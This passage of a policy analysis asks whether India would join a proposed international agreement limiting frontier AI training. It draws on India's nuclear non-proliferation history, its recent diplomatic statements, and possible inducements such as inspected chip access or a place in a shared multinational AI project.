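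None of these signs would reveal target A, a model just over the draft's limit, because an existing Indian team could train one without buying anything or hiring anyone.

### India's likely view

India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested one before 1967. Indian governments have always called the treaty discriminatory, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. India kept its weapons despite American sanctions after the 1998 tests, and the United States lifted most of those sanctions within about three years.

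Under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues, India would give up the right to build models as strong as those the United States and China already have, which are terms Indian diplomats would find familiar. The council that governs the agreement would start with those two countries as its only members, and they would also interview other countries' researchers and supply auditors for high-risk organisations. Companies could keep using models they trained before the agreement, and the strongest of those are American and Chinese. India's best-known home-built model probably falls just below the agreement's limit.

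The draft is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, though this may not persuade a government that started late. It would stop the leaders from training anything larger, whereas the five nuclear powers went on building weapons for decades.

India's public statements have stressed access much more than restraint. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where 86 countries signed a declaration with only voluntary commitments (eNCA, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). António Guterres told the summit that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks at India-AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In July a junior foreign minister promised the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva that India would help make AI safe and inclusive (IANS, *India remains committed to shape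 safe AI future*, 2026). In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*, 2026).

India has also avoided tying itself to China's plans for AI governance by staying out of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, warns that this could leave India isolated. India has moved closer to the United States instead, and its November declaration with the Pax Silica countries covers critical minerals, chip design and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

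India does not fully trust American suppliers either. Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that India obtained a promise of continued access to AI after restrictions involving Anthropic. On 3 December, Jaishankar called both national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

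Some Indian commentators want the country to take the dangers of frontier AI more seriously. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column named after the Indian principle of non-violence, argues that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. Mithun MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026) complains that the September declaration of the BRICS group of emerging economies, also issued in New Delhi, put no restraint on frontier development. The article calls for a temporary pause with independent evaluators inside the laboratories, but insists that it must not preserve the American and Chinese lead. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider use of AI is a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown.

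Speeches at summits are weak evidence of what a government would do in a negotiation. Still, India would probably refuse an agreement that the United States and China had already drafted, and bargain hard over one it had helped to write.

### What might persuade India to join

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes pressuring states outside the agreement with trade restrictions and sanctions, and eventually disabling or seizing the hardware of any that came close to superintelligence. It gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue dangerous technology. Neither is much like India, which trades heavily with most of the agreement's likely members and has nuclear weapons. Bombing an Indian data centre would be far more dangerous than sabotaging an Iranian centrifuge plant.

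India's nuclear history suggests a better approach. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India although it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and placed 14 of its 22 reactors under international safeguards, which included inspections. India negotiated this deal itself and got fuel and technology from it. A similar deal on AI might let India buy chips freely if inspectors could check how its largest clusters used them.

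The draft agreement already offers members something close to this. Members could normally buy chips and keep them at home under supervision, and the MIRI team also proposes giving poorer members access to shared clusters. This would suit India well, because most Indian start-ups that ask for GPUs want to run existing models, which the agreement allows. It would also take only a small share of the world's AI chips. One per cent of those sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, ten times what the IndiaAI Mission's providers have probably installed. India would want its chips on its own soil because it worries about a kill switch.

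A share in building frontier AI would be a bigger prize. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized countries pool their money, chips and researchers in one project, with a few central sites and shared rights to the resulting models. K. VijayRaghavan, a former Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government, is a co-author, which suggests some interest among Indian experts. Joshi (2026) similarly argues in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that most countries cannot realistically be completely independent in AI, but need not depend on the United States or China.

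However, the project would aim to build the kind of model that the draft agreement bans, so it could work as an inducement only if the agreement promised India a place in whatever joint project eventually restarts frontier development. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the limits. Finke warns that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that a state could keep the limits in place by refusing to take part if the agreement made its participation a condition for ending them. That power might give India a reason to join, but it might also make the United States unwilling to offer those terms.

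Without such a promise, a multinational project could become the most serious threat from outside the agreement. Abecassis and colleagues expect five planned European sites to hold more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together, those sites would have more than enough chips for target C if they could all work on one training run. India could supply many of the engineers. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore be much less safe than one that included Europe.
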